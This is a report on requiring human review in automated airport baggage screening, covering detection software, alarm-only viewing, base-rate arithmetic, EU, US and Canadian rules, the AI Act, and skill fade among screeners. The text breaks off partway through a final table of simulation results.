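# Requiring Human Review in Automated Airport Security Screening: Lost Benefits and Added Human Error

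## How automated screening works and where human review can be put back

Before passengers board, airport security screening checks them and their belongings for weapons, explosives and other items that someone could use to attack an aircraft. An X-ray machine makes an image of each bag. For a long time, a security officer called a screener looked at every image, judged whether anything in it was suspicious, and either let the bag go or pulled it aside for a search. Software now does much of this work. It can mark the spot in a bag that may hold an explosive or a knife, and in some systems it clears bags without anyone seeing their images.

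Regulators and airports can therefore let the software's result stand, or they can impose a review requirement, a rule that a person must examine the image or the alarm before the bag moves on. Review takes time and staff, and it may catch some of the software's errors but adds human ones. "Partial de-automation", which is not an established term in the field, describes returning to a person part of a screening decision that software could make, or already makes, alone.

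### One cabin bag, from tray to release

Passengers put their bags in trays, which a belt carries into the scanner. At many checkpoints they must take out laptops and liquids first. An older machine takes one or more flat X-ray pictures, in which the bag's contents overlap. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image that a screener can rotate or view in slices. *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, a 2024 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that CT images are noisier than flat ones and that rotating and slicing them slows the screener down. Researchers at CASRA, a Swiss centre that studies screening and also makes software for airports, wrote the study. CASRA and the university researchers associated with it have produced much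 of the published work on screeners and automation.

Software then analyses the image. An explosive detection system (EDS) alarms on material that may be explosive, and automated prohibited items detection (APID) software alarms on objects such as guns and knives. The analysis usually takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, according to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), which surveyed the makers of APID software. If the software alarms, it draws a coloured box around the suspect area of the image.

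In the traditional arrangement, a screener then views the image, whether or not the software has drawn a box on it, and either clears the bag or sends it to a secondary search. There an officer may test the bag for traces of explosives, open it, and look for whatever caused the concern. The officer then either returns the bag to its owner or keeps the item and alerts the authorities.

The screener who views checkpoint images may be in another room. Kuhn (2017), in *Centralised image processing*, looked at European airports that send these images over a network. Once human image viewing is a separate job done away from the lane, an airport can reduce or restore it without rebuilding the lane.

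The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) usefully divides an inspection into functions, each of which designers can assign to a person or a machine. These include search (finding the suspicious area), decision (judging whether it is a threat) and response (what happens to the bag). In the explosives scanners of the 1990s, the machine searched and the person decided. The council thought this a reasonable first step because human visual search is unreliable. The disputes of the past few years are mostly about whether a person or a machine should make the decision.

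### Material and shape

EDS and APID software work on different properties of a bag, and the difference affects what a human check can add.

An EDS estimates the density of each object in the image and, on many machines, its effective atomic number, a single figure that reflects the mix of elements in it. It compares these values with those of known explosives. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, explain that this method produces false alarms because some harmless materials have the same density and atomic number as explosives, and a CT scanner does not measure chemical composition. A manufacturer can narrow the range of values that sets off an alarm, but beyond some point the machine will miss more explosives.

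APID software uses deep learning. Its makers train it on hundreds or thousands of images of each type of prohibited item, and it then picks out similar shapes in new bags. The makers who gave figures to CASRA reported detection rates above 80% for almost all categories, often above 90%, and false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. Each company used its own test items, so the figures are rough and cannot be used to rank the products. They also date from 2023, and the field has moved quickly since.

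According to the survey, none of the makers lets its software keep learning at the checkpoint. Almost no bags contain a prohibited item, so a program that adjusted itself to daily traffic might stop raising alarms altogether.

When APID software mistakes another object for a knife, a screener can often see the error in the image, because people recognise shapes well. An EDS alarm is harder to judge. The colours on the screen stand for materials, but the machine assigns them from its own X-ray measurements, so the screener has no independent view of what the object is made of. The screener can still use context to judge the alarm, by checking whether the suspect block is where a harmless object would be and whether anything near it looks like part of a device.

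### Why hold baggage came first

Passengers cannot reach their hold baggage during a flight, so a working bomb in a suitcase endangers the aircraft but a gun or a knife does not. Airports could therefore automate hold baggage screening with EDS software alone, which is designed to detect explosives, years before APID software was good enough to use. Cabin bags must also be checked for weapons such as knives, which an EDS does not detect.

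At Long Beach Airport in California, a machine can clear hold baggage without human review. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at American airports, described the system in 2022. Conveyor belts carry each suitcase through one of two CT-based explosive detection systems (EDS), each able to process 600 bags an hour. If the EDS clears a bag, the bag continues to the aircraft "without any TSA contact", in TSA's words. If the EDS raises an alarm, an officer in another location views the image and follows a set protocol to either clear the bag or send it to a search table. Engineers call these steps Level 1 (the machine), Level 2 (the officer at the screen) and Level 3 (the search).

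At that time, TSA officers physically inspected about 5% of checked bags nationwide, or roughly 70,000 of the 1.4 million bags checked each day. TSA gave no figure for bags that set off an alarm but were cleared by an officer on the screen, so the 5% does not show how often the machines alarmed.

### Four arrangements, in order of automation

Airports can combine software and screeners in four basic ways. The table runs from the least automated to the most.

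| Arrangement | If the machine alarms | If the machine does not alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A person views every image, with the machine as an aid | A screener sees the marked image and clears the bag or sends it to search | A screener views the image and clears the bag or sends it to search |
| Image on alarm only, with on-screen alarm resolution | A screener sees the marked image and clears the bag or sends it to search | The bag goes through and nobody sees its image |
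| Automated decision | The bag goes straight to a search | The bag goes through and nobody sees its image |
| No person at all | Equipment settles the alarm | The bag goes through and nobody sees its image |

Screeners still usually view the image of every cabin bag. EASA classes this as low-level automation because the boxes on the screen only direct the screener's attention.

The Long Beach arrangement, called image on alarm only or alarm-only viewing, is now reaching the checkpoint. In April 2026 Smiths Detection (2026), a scanner manufacturer, announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference had certified its APID software for one of its CT scanners, a step towards alarm-only viewing of cabin bags. Dutch and German authorities had already approved the software. SeeTrue, a competitor, says that some airports already use its certified software in this way. In Canada, *Beyond the Checkpoint*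 (2026), a bulletin from the screening authority CATSA, reports tests of the arrangement on a cabin CT scanner at a test facility and plans for an airport trial. In the United States, TSA has demonstrated the idea to industry partners and certified APID software from two makers. One of these products, which SeeTrue (2026) says is used in some American lanes, sends its results to the screener's display, so it may be only an aid there.

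When the decision is automated, no one reviews the alarm on screen, and a screener first deals with it at the search table, with the bag at hand. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared this with on-screen alarm resolution and with no automation, using screeners from two international airports. The automated decision in their study covered only explosives. An airport with an EDS but no APID software still needs someone to check the images for guns and knives, even if every explosives alarm leads directly to a search. The third row of the table therefore applies in full to a cabin bag only where both kinds of software are running.

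The last arrangement is mostly theoretical. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025), from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, states that newer EDS and APID technology can run with no input from a screener. This is true of judging the image, but today a person still opens the suspicious bags. In 1999, the National Research Council identified resolving alarms as the part of screening least likely to become automatic, and that forecast has held up well.

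Partial de-automation means moving back up this table. If an airport uses image on alarm only, a regulator might require its screeners to view every image again. An airport that sends alarmed bags straight to a search might instead let screeners try to clear them on screen first. The law often limits which rows an airport may choose.

### How often an alarm is real

Three quantities describe how well any of these arrangements performs. The hit rate is the share of bags with a threat that the system stops. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it stops. Prevalence is the share of all bags that contain a threat.

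The first two can refer to the machine, to the screener, or to both working together, and it is easy to confuse them. American certification tests, as Martz and Crawford describe them, measured the EDS alone. They excluded the officers who cleared alarms and searched bags, and the required speed of 450 bags an hour did not include the time those officers needed. The National Research Council had complained about this ten years earlier and asked the authorities to certify person and equipment together, because the two sometimes performed well below the equipment alone.

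*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) gives machine hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20% for cabin EDS that take several flat views. It describes prevalence only as "extremely low".

An illustration shows what low prevalence does. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a threat, and that the machine has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are made up, although the two rates lie within the published ranges. Out of a million bags, one holds a threat, and the machine alarms on it nine times out of ten: 0.9 real alarms on average. The other 999,999 bags produce about 100,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 111,000 is then real. In general, with prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

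share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Researchers call this share the positive predictive value. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) cites several studies in which people followed a machine's alarms more readily as this value rose.

A better hit rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the machine caught every threat, that share would be one in 100,000. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% helps far more, raising the share to about one in 11,000. Even then, a screener could check alarms for years without encountering a real one.

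Airports deliberately make threats appear more common than they are. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored images of threats into images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they detect. Together, TIP and covert tests raise the share of images that show a threat to about 2% to 4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. Laboratory studies use a similar share. In Huegli and colleagues' experiment, 4.2% of the images contained explosives, and the simulated EDS had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. By the formula above, roughly 27% of its alarms were real, so an alarm in that laboratory was some 30,000 times as likely to be real as one in the made-up airport. People search differently when targets are rare, so laboratory results may not carry over to a checkpoint.

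### Two meanings of "human review"

A call for human review of automated screening can mean that a person should check what the machine flagged or what it cleared. These two kinds of review have opposite effects on the results.

When a screener checks flagged bags and can clear alarms, the system stops a threat only if the machine raises an alarm and the screener upholds it. This check cannot raise the hit rate above the machine's own, but it reduces false alarms and searches. In the same illustration, if the screener upholds 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, the system's hit rate falls from 90% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and its false alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%.

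A screener who checks only the bags that the machine cleared can stop some of them but can't release any that the machine stopped, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. If the screener catches half of the threats that the machine missed and wrongly stops 3% of the harmless bags it cleared, the hit rate rises to 95% and the false alarm rate to 12.7%.

Checking alarms also takes less work than checking cleared bags. In the hypothetical airport, a screener who checks alarms views 100,000 images per million bags, while one who checks cleared bags views 900,000. Only about one in nine million cleared bags contains a threat, and a flagged bag is 81 times as likely to contain one. This is why the National Research Council regarded the moment when an officer clears an alarmed bag as potentially dangerous, and it is also the best argument for focusing scarce attention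 on that decision. Checking cleared bags is still useful because nobody else will find the threats in them before the flight.

When a screener views every image with the machine as an aid, both checks happen in a single look, and a rule worded only as "a person must review the image" doesn't specify which check it requires. For hold baggage at Long Beach, for example, an officer reviews every image that the EDS sends on after an alarm. People do therefore review the machine's decisions, but most suitcases travel without anyone having looked at them.

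## What current rules say about who must look at the image

In European Union law, whether a screener must view the image of a cabin bag depends on the equipment in the lane. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since 1 April 2023, requires a screener to view every image from plain X-ray equipment. If the lane has an EDS, the airport can have either a screener view each image or APID software analyse it. The second option makes alarm-only viewing of cabin bags lawful in the EU. The same rules apply to the belongings of staff and crew.

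APID software counts as a screening method only in combination with an EDS. This makes sense because the software does not automatically check for explosives, and neither does an older, plain X-ray machine. An airport could use the software as an aid on such a machine, but its screeners would still have to view every image.

The Commission gave little explanation for letting software take the screener's place. It attributed the amendments to changes in the threat and recent developments in technology. APID software must meet three performance standards, but the Commission has published no required detection rate, and the details of the standards are in a separate, unpublished decision. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the software must perform, or whether the standard is higher or lower than what a screener achieves.

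The regulation requires the airport to reject a bag or screen it again if "the screener" cannot determine whether it contains a prohibited article. This requirement fits alarm-only lanes badly, because no screener assesses a bag unless the software raises an alarm. It can only sensibly apply to bags that a screener examines.

### What happens after an alarm

The EU has different rules for alarms on objects and alarms on materials. When APID software alarms on an object, a screener must resolve the alarm to their own satisfaction, to reasonably ensure that no prohibited article gets through. The regulation does not specify how, so a screener who can see that a suspected knife is something else may clear the bag on screen.

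When an EDS alarms, the airport must normally screen the bag again by an additional method, such as a hand search or a test for explosive traces. A second look at the image is not enough. An EDS must also alarm when something in the bag prevents it from doing its analysis, so an alarm does not always mean that it detected a possible explosive.

As an exception, screeners may clear an EDS alarm on their own judgement if the airport installed the EDS before 1 July 2023 and uses it without APID software. They need an additional method only when they cannot tell what the article is.

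| Equipment in the lane | Who or what examines each image | After an EDS alarm | After an APID alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | A screener | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| EDS from before July 2023, no APID software | A screener | The screener may clear the bag if the article is clear | Does not arise |
| Newer EDS, no APID software | A screener | The bag goes to an additional screening method | Does not arise |
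| EDS of any age with APID software | The software, or a screener if the airport prefers | The bag goes to an additional screening method | A screener resolves the alarm, on screen or by a search |

The rules fit what screeners can judge from an image: shape rather than material. In a European alarm-only lane, screeners therefore resolve weapons alarms on screen, while the decision on explosives is automated.

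An airport that adds APID software to an old EDS loses the exception for older machines. At the hypothetical airport described earlier, the EDS alarms on 10% of harmless bags and screeners clear four out of five of those alarms. Without APID software, the screeners view 1,000 images for every 1,000 harmless bags, and 20 bags go on to another check because of an explosives alarm. With APID software, the screeners need to view only the images on which it alarms, but all 100 bags with an EDS alarm must go to another check. Suppliers' figures for the viewing time their software saves therefore don't measure how much labour the airport saves overall, because the extra checks also take work.

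Even if an airport uses APID software, passengers must still take large electronics or liquids out of their bags when the airport's type of EDS requires it.

### How a country can put the screener back

No airport has to use the APID option, and a national government can take it away. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the framework law for European aviation security, allows member states to apply stricter measures than the common standards. A country could therefore require screeners to view every cabin bag image, which would be the simplest form of partial de-automation.

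To use this power, the government must base the measure on a risk assessment, and the measure must be relevant, objective, non-discriminatory and proportional to the risk. The government must also inform the Commission, unless the measure covers only a particular flight on a particular date. A test in which screeners caught threats that the software had missed would be a much better basis for a rule requiring human review than a general feeling that people ought to be involved.

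The additional viewing also costs money, and each country may decide how much of the cost of security the state, airports, airlines or passengers bear. The state may share the cost of stricter measures with passengers. In its rules for cargo, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits a screener to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from it. Under a similar limit, an airport would need three people to keep two screens constantly staffed.

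European law also requires screeners to maintain the skill they would need if they had to view every image again. Since 1 January 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required everyone who operates X-ray or EDS equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test, both at first certification and at each renewal. The test must cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the person's job, with images of varying difficulty. The regulation does not exempt screeners who see only alarmed images.

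Later amendments have not changed the viewing rules since 2023. The most recent, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), mainly concerns cargo, airport supplies, access control and explosive detection dogs.

### From permission to usable software

Airports could not use the 2023 permission until authorities had approved software for it, which took about two years. SeeTrue (2026) says it received Dutch national certification in April 2025. Tests under the common programme of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 countries, took longer. ECAC (2026) lists the notification dates for evaluated APID software as 7 January 2026 for SeeTrue's product and 10 April 2026 for Smiths Detection's. These were the only two products on the list when ECAC updated it on 28 July, and both meet standard 1.

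The makers call this result ECAC certification, as does the trade press, for example Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. However, ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment* page states that the evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that each country's aviation security authority remains responsible for both. The 2026 results spare national authorities from repeating the tests, but an airport cannot switch to alarm-only viewing just because its software is on the list. With some exceptions, EU law also requires newly installed APID software to carry an "EU Stamp" marking or a provisional version of it.

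Each evaluation covers a specific setup. Its entry lists the scanner models, the version of the detection algorithm, the operating instructions for staff, and even the permitted trays. In May 2026, ECAC recorded a change to the Smiths Detection configuration after deciding that it did not affect detection. Evidence that a machine can clear bags alone therefore applies only to one version of the software on one kind of scanner. If the manufacturer retrains the software, the earlier test no longer directly measures the version in use.

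Some European authorities approved alarm-only software before ECAC had settled how to monitor the screeners who use it. In its February newsletter, ECAC (2026) reported that its technical experts were preparing a paper on threat image projection (TIP) for APID software and image on alarm. TIP has to work differently when screeners no longer view most images. ECAC's training experts were considering research on the side effects of false automatic alarms.

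### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.

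Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so the Act isn't a reason to review every image. An alarm-only lane could plausibly meet the article's standard if trained staff monitored the software's performance and could switch the lane back to full viewing, even though nobody would look at the images of most bags. Legal scholars dispute how much such oversight achieves.

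Article 14 does not apply directly to baggage scanners. Annex I of the Act divides existing product laws into two groups. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, such as those on medical devices. Regulation 300/2008 is in Section B, where the sector's own law continues to govern. However, Article 102 of the Act adds a requirement to Regulation 300/2008. When the Commission adopts detailed measures on the technical specifications, approval and use of security equipment that involves AI, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

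This duty binds the Commission rather than airports or scanner makers. Because human oversight only has to be "taken into account", the Commission could consider it and still conclude that alarm-only viewing is acceptable. The lawmakers wanted to leave the existing system in place. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, the Commission should act without interfering with each sector's own governance and enforcement.

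It is also unclear whether the duty covers the viewing rule. European Parliament and Council legislation lists "requirements and procedures for screening" separately from specifications and procedures for security equipment, and the new sentence mentions only equipment. The duty clearly covers a performance standard for APID software, but a rule on who views the image could be a screening procedure, a rule on the use of equipment, or both.

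The new sentence is in the consolidated text of Regulation 300/2008 dated 2 August 2026. The Commission's February 2026 amendment came before that date, so it does not show how the Commission will apply the duty.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed other parts of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products. Article 14 will not apply directly to baggage scanners on either date, because the law governing them is in Section B.

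The EU has since extended the Section B approach to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the omnibus moved machinery there from Section A to avoid overlapping rules. The treatment of airport scanners is therefore not an outdated exception that lawmakers are about to remove.

The omnibus also narrowed the Act's definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience and has no bearing on safety. Makers of APID software could hardly rely on this exclusion, even though they sell the software partly as a way to save labour. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, as a scanner program's failure to detect a weapon would.

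### Faces and passenger records

The AI Act's strictest review requirement covers remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces with a database of many people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. Those are some of the main reasons an airport would search for a face, so the exception may matter more than the rule. Like the other duties for stand-alone systems, the requirement applies from December 2027.

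EU law requires two people to confirm some face matches, but this rule does not cover the more common comparison of a passenger's face with that passenger's own document or enrolled image. For entry to the secure part of an airport, the European Commission accepts biometric verification in place of a boarding card, provided the system confirms that the person holds a valid authorisation. An electronic gate that admits one person at a time can control the entrance without an officer, so nobody has to confirm the match.

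Airlines send booking data, called passenger name records (PNR), to national units that compare them with police databases and risk criteria. Under an older rule, the EU's 2016 PNR Directive, a person must individually review every automated match before the authorities decide whether to act. The authorities may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a passenger based solely on automated processing.

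According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, automated processing in 2019 selected 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected. After human review, the units passed on 0.11% to the authorities. Reviewers therefore dropped about four in five of the people the software had selected, which shows why someone checks. These numbers don't cover passengers whom the software should have selected but didn't, because the directive does not require anyone to review them.

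The review requirements for faces and passenger records both apply to positive matches, and they protect people from the consequences of a false match. A false alarm on a cabin bag usually delays the passenger by a few minutes, while a missed weapon can endanger everyone on the flight. The rule that a screener must view every plain X-ray image covers bags that nothing has flagged, so it also guards against misses. A review requirement modelled on the PNR Directive would require human review only of flagged bags.

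### The United States

US law assigns the screening of passengers and their property to federal employees, or to private contractors under federal supervision. It has no public provision like the EU's on who must view each image. The TSA sets the procedures and keeps them confidential as sensitive security information.

According to TSA's public description of its checkpoint CT scanners, software looks for explosives and an officer can examine the image. If a bag needs a further check, an officer inspects it. Human viewing is therefore described as normal practice, but the description doesn't establish whether an officer must view the image of every bag, even when the software raises no alarm. TSA could probably switch to having officers view only the images that trigger an alarm by changing its confidential procedures, whereas the EU had to publish an amendment.

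A broader federal policy would also be relevant to that decision. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21 on the government's use of AI. The memorandum classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that cleared cabin bags without an officer would appear to fit that description.

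Agencies had a year to apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI. They must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, they must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the oversight rule does not require a person to review every result. An agency could meet it with good monitoring and a way to restore human viewing quickly.

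An agency can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system if its chief AI officer determines in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. If evidence showed that officers made an automated screening system less accurate, TSA could use the first ground to argue against a human check. Long queues alone would make a weaker case, since TSA would have to show that they seriously obstructed critical operations.

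### Canada

Canada is testing alarm-only viewing before its regulator has decided what the software must detect. In December 2025, CATSA was waiting for approval to try APID software, which it expected to make screening smoother and possibly reduce searches. That month it began collecting data at Toronto Pearson, using APID software on an X-ray machine that takes several flat views. By June 2026, it was reviewing the data for detection performance and false alarms.

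The alarm-only test on a CT scanner is separate. CATSA now presents it mainly as a security measure that should direct officers' attention to riskier images and make detection more consistent. It has not published results that show whether it does.

Transport Canada, the government department that regulates aviation security, will have to decide what the software must detect and how to approve it. CATSA had formally opened discussions on these questions by June and was working with the department to start an airport trial. The decision could affect a growing share of Canadian checkpoints, as CATSA went from 46 CT scanners at eight airports in December 2025 to 83 at ten airports six months later.

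## The case for requiring a person to review

Equipment makers and airport organisations often say that people should stay involved in screening decisions. Igor Kudryashov, chief executive of the software maker Quantum Detection, argues in International Security Journal's *Exploring AI and human oversight in security screening* that screening "should not become fully autonomous". Smiths Detection's *Airport weapon detection* assigns repetitive analysis to machines and ambiguous cases and judgement to people. *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* (2026), from ACI-NA, the trade association for North American airports, describes people as "central to the adjudication process". *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes human oversight among its safeguards.

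Human review often means less than having a person look at every bag. Kudryashov would have software screen bags first and people judge alarms, inspect further and respond. Smiths Detection hopes that checkpoints will eventually move to alarm-only viewing, where staff see only the images that raise an alarm. Makers also have a commercial reason to describe AI as assisting staff, because, as Kudryashov observes, regulators and customers are far more comfortable with AI that assists trained staff than with AI that tries to replace them.

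The stricter position is that a screener must view every cabin bag image. It appears most clearly in regulation, such as the EU rule for lanes without APID software. Unions that represent screeners also have an interest in it, because alarm-only viewing needs fewer people at the screens. Not all of the four main arguments for human review support viewing every image.

### Objects the software has no category for

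Neither an EDS nor APID software will reliably alarm on a material or object that its makers did not think to include. In slides about a project with Duke University to build weapon detection software, Smiths Detection called the list of prohibited items "seemingly endless" and said characterising every item was impossible. A screener, however, may notice that an unfamiliar object looks home-made or out of place.

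An incident at Boston's Logan airport shows how much a scanner's detection depends on what it was designed to find. In March 2023, three body scanners did not alarm on a training aid that a TSA officer was carrying. A manager reported this, and the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, asked for an investigation. TSA (2024) concluded that the machines had not failed. Staff used the aid to show officers what an explosive can look and feel like, and its material had badly degraded. A government explosives laboratory confirmed that the aid was outside the range the scanners were designed to detect.

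Supporters of human review can fairly cite TSA's own defence that the scanners worked as designed, since they still raised no alarm for an object that worried a security manager. But the incident provides little evidence about whether image review would have helped, because American body scanners mark suspect areas on a generic outline of a person, and the officer has no image to check when there is no alarm. The staff in Boston knew about the aid because one of them was carrying it. The incident also doesn't prove that the scanners would have missed a real explosive. It does suggest that staff can find possible gaps by testing machines with unusual objects, without anyone having to view every bag.

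Screeners plausibly notice odd objects in baggage, but researchers have to measure how often, and screeners, like the software, learn from sets of known threats. Some developers want the software to pass only difficult bags to a person. In Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, one developer estimates that these make up less than 5% of bags, and the software would clear the rest or send them to a secondary inspection. This works only if the software correctly identifies difficult bags. If it has no category for an object, it may clear the bag without flagging any uncertainty.

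A random sample of cleared bags would deal with this problem better. Suppose screeners view 2% of the bags that the software clears, and the software always misses a prohibited item found in one bag in 10,000. Out of a million bags, about two with that item would reach a screener, so the airport would have a fair chance of discovering that the software misses it. If the item were in only one bag in a million, a screener would see an example about once in 50 million bags. Sampling can reveal that the software misses a common item, but it is very unlikely to catch a single bag with a bomb in it. Anyone who believes a screener would recognise that bomb still has a reason to want every image viewed.

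### Attackers who learn

Scanners with the same hardware and software tend to produce the same result for the same bag. An attacker who learned that one of them missed an item could expect the others to miss it too. Human screeners vary in experience and attention, and passengers cannot choose who will view their bags.

Suppose a program always misses a certain item and a screener catches it half the time. Ten bags with the item would all get past the program. If ten screeners each judged one bag independently, the chance of all ten getting through would be one in 1,024. This difference matters if a plot needs several bags to get through, or if one discovery would expose the rest. An attacker who needs only one success would have an even chance with each bag, and would almost certainly get at least one of the ten through. Kudryashov treats this variation in human judgment as a weakness, because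 the result depends on who is working and on which shift.

In 2024, many scanners at European airports needed correction at once. Scanners that meet the EU's C3 standard can screen bags with liquids and laptops still inside, so airports that used them could drop the limit of 100 ml per container. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) restored the limit for these scanners from 1 September 2024, after national experts and laboratories confirmed that the approved configurations needed revision to improve their performance. The Commission had already suspended its approval of one configuration in April, and the restored limit covered all of them. Business Travel News Europe's *EU airports told to restore 100ml hand luggage rule* quotes the Commission as saying that this was "a temporary technical issue" rather than a response to a new threat. The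 British government had taken a similar step in June.

To escape the restriction, manufacturers had to revise their scanners and have them retested. ACI EUROPE, the European airports' association, complained in *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* that there was no timeline or process for lifting it. Genovese (2025) reports in *EU airports set to ditch 100ml liquid limit for hand baggage* that ECAC approved a successfully tested solution in June 2025. ACI EUROPE's *Europe's airports issue stark warning* (2025) reports that the EU allowed containers of up to 2 litres on Smiths Detection's recertified scanners the next month, while other makers were still waiting.

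Bluewin's *EU paves the way for more liquids in airplane hand luggage* reports about 700 scanners with the approved technology in use or being installed in 21 EU countries. The higher liquid limit has since spread unevenly. By January 2026 it applied throughout Heathrow but not at most European airports (Dell'Anna and Jaivenois, 2026, *Liquid anxiety*). Shannon in Ireland adopted it only in September (Falconer, 2026, *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres*).

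The episode supports the worry about relying on similar machines everywhere. The restriction applied to all the approved configurations at once, and lifting it for even one manufacturer took almost eleven months. A regulator can warn screeners about a new threat within a day, but retrained software has to be tested first.

Even so, the Commission reported no sign that an attacker had exploited the weakness. Screeners at these checkpoints were probably already viewing every image, because European authorities had not yet approved APID software for alarm-only viewing in September 2024. The Commission evidently did not think this review made up for the scanners' shortcomings, because it restricted liquids. That was reasonable, since screeners cannot tell what a liquid is made of without relying on the scanner.

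Airports can also make screening less predictable without having a person view every image, by searching bags at random or using software from more than one maker. The 2024 regulation allows airports to keep using equipment whose approval the Commission has suspended if they add suitable safeguards. Having a person view every image could be one of these safeguards for faults that screeners can see.

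### Someone to answer for the result

When an officer stops a bag, its owner can ask why, explain what is in it, and perhaps have the decision reversed on the spot. Software typically draws a box on the image without giving a reason the passenger could dispute. If a weapon gets through, investigators can question the screener who viewed the bag. Kudryashov wants people to keep the final decision partly because he thinks this strengthens trust in the system.

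Accountability is a better argument for reviewing stopped bags than cleared ones. But even when a machine decides to stop a bag, an officer opens it, so the passenger deals with a person who can see the object itself before any serious consequence follows. The civil liberties concern is greater for face matches and passenger records.

When an alarm-only lane misses a threat, nobody has decided to release that bag. A review requirement would give investigators someone to question, but the screener may have had little time and no independent way to judge the material. Approving every image could make that screener the person to blame without making the threat much easier to find. Holden and colleagues also recommend regular audits and holding vendors accountable, which would place responsibility on the organisations that build and run the system. Automation bias, which they list as a risk,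 makes a screener's approval less valuable as a safeguard.

The Boston case shows that holding organisations to account can also work badly. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general declined to investigate, so TSA investigated its own machines and managers. It replied a year after the referral, and the public version of the reply omits much of the technical detail. Local managers had taken the scanners out of service, recalibrated them and asked for a technician's check, and TSA found that they had acted properly.

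TSA concluded that the scanners worked as designed, but that does not settle whether they should have been designed to detect more. The authority that sets the detection requirements can answer for that choice, but a screener at the checkpoint cannot. Outside investigators with access to the secret details could hold that authority to account.

### Skills that fade without practice

If software clears most bags alone, screeners see far fewer ordinary images. Screeners need to know what ordinary bags look like to recognise an unusual one, so they may be badly prepared to take over when the software fails or an authority withdraws its approval. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes the everyday work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions.

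Gan and Gan (2026) model this concern mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Their model applies to any organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors, though they did not study airports. At a checkpoint, an error would be a bag containing a threat.

The model adds up three sources of evidence:

I = I₀ + NK + G

Here I₀ is what people can detect without special training, K is their trained skill, N is the number of inspection steps, and G is what the automated checker contributes. G falls when the checker fails. For a fixed false alarm rate, the hit rate is:

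hit rate = Φ(b√I − a)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the strength of the signal from the error, and a is a threshold that rises as the permitted false alarm rate falls. More evidence from either a person or the checker raises the hit rate.

Skill fades over time, and new practice or training takes time to have an effect. A careful organisation takes this into account and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. With a better checker, each additional unit of human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker works. The organisation therefore invests less in skill, and its staff perform worse if the checker fails.

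Gan and Gan simulated three organisations with different checkers and a false alarm rate of 5%. Each had relied on its checker for a long time before it failed.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Hit rate while it works | Hit rate when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
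| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

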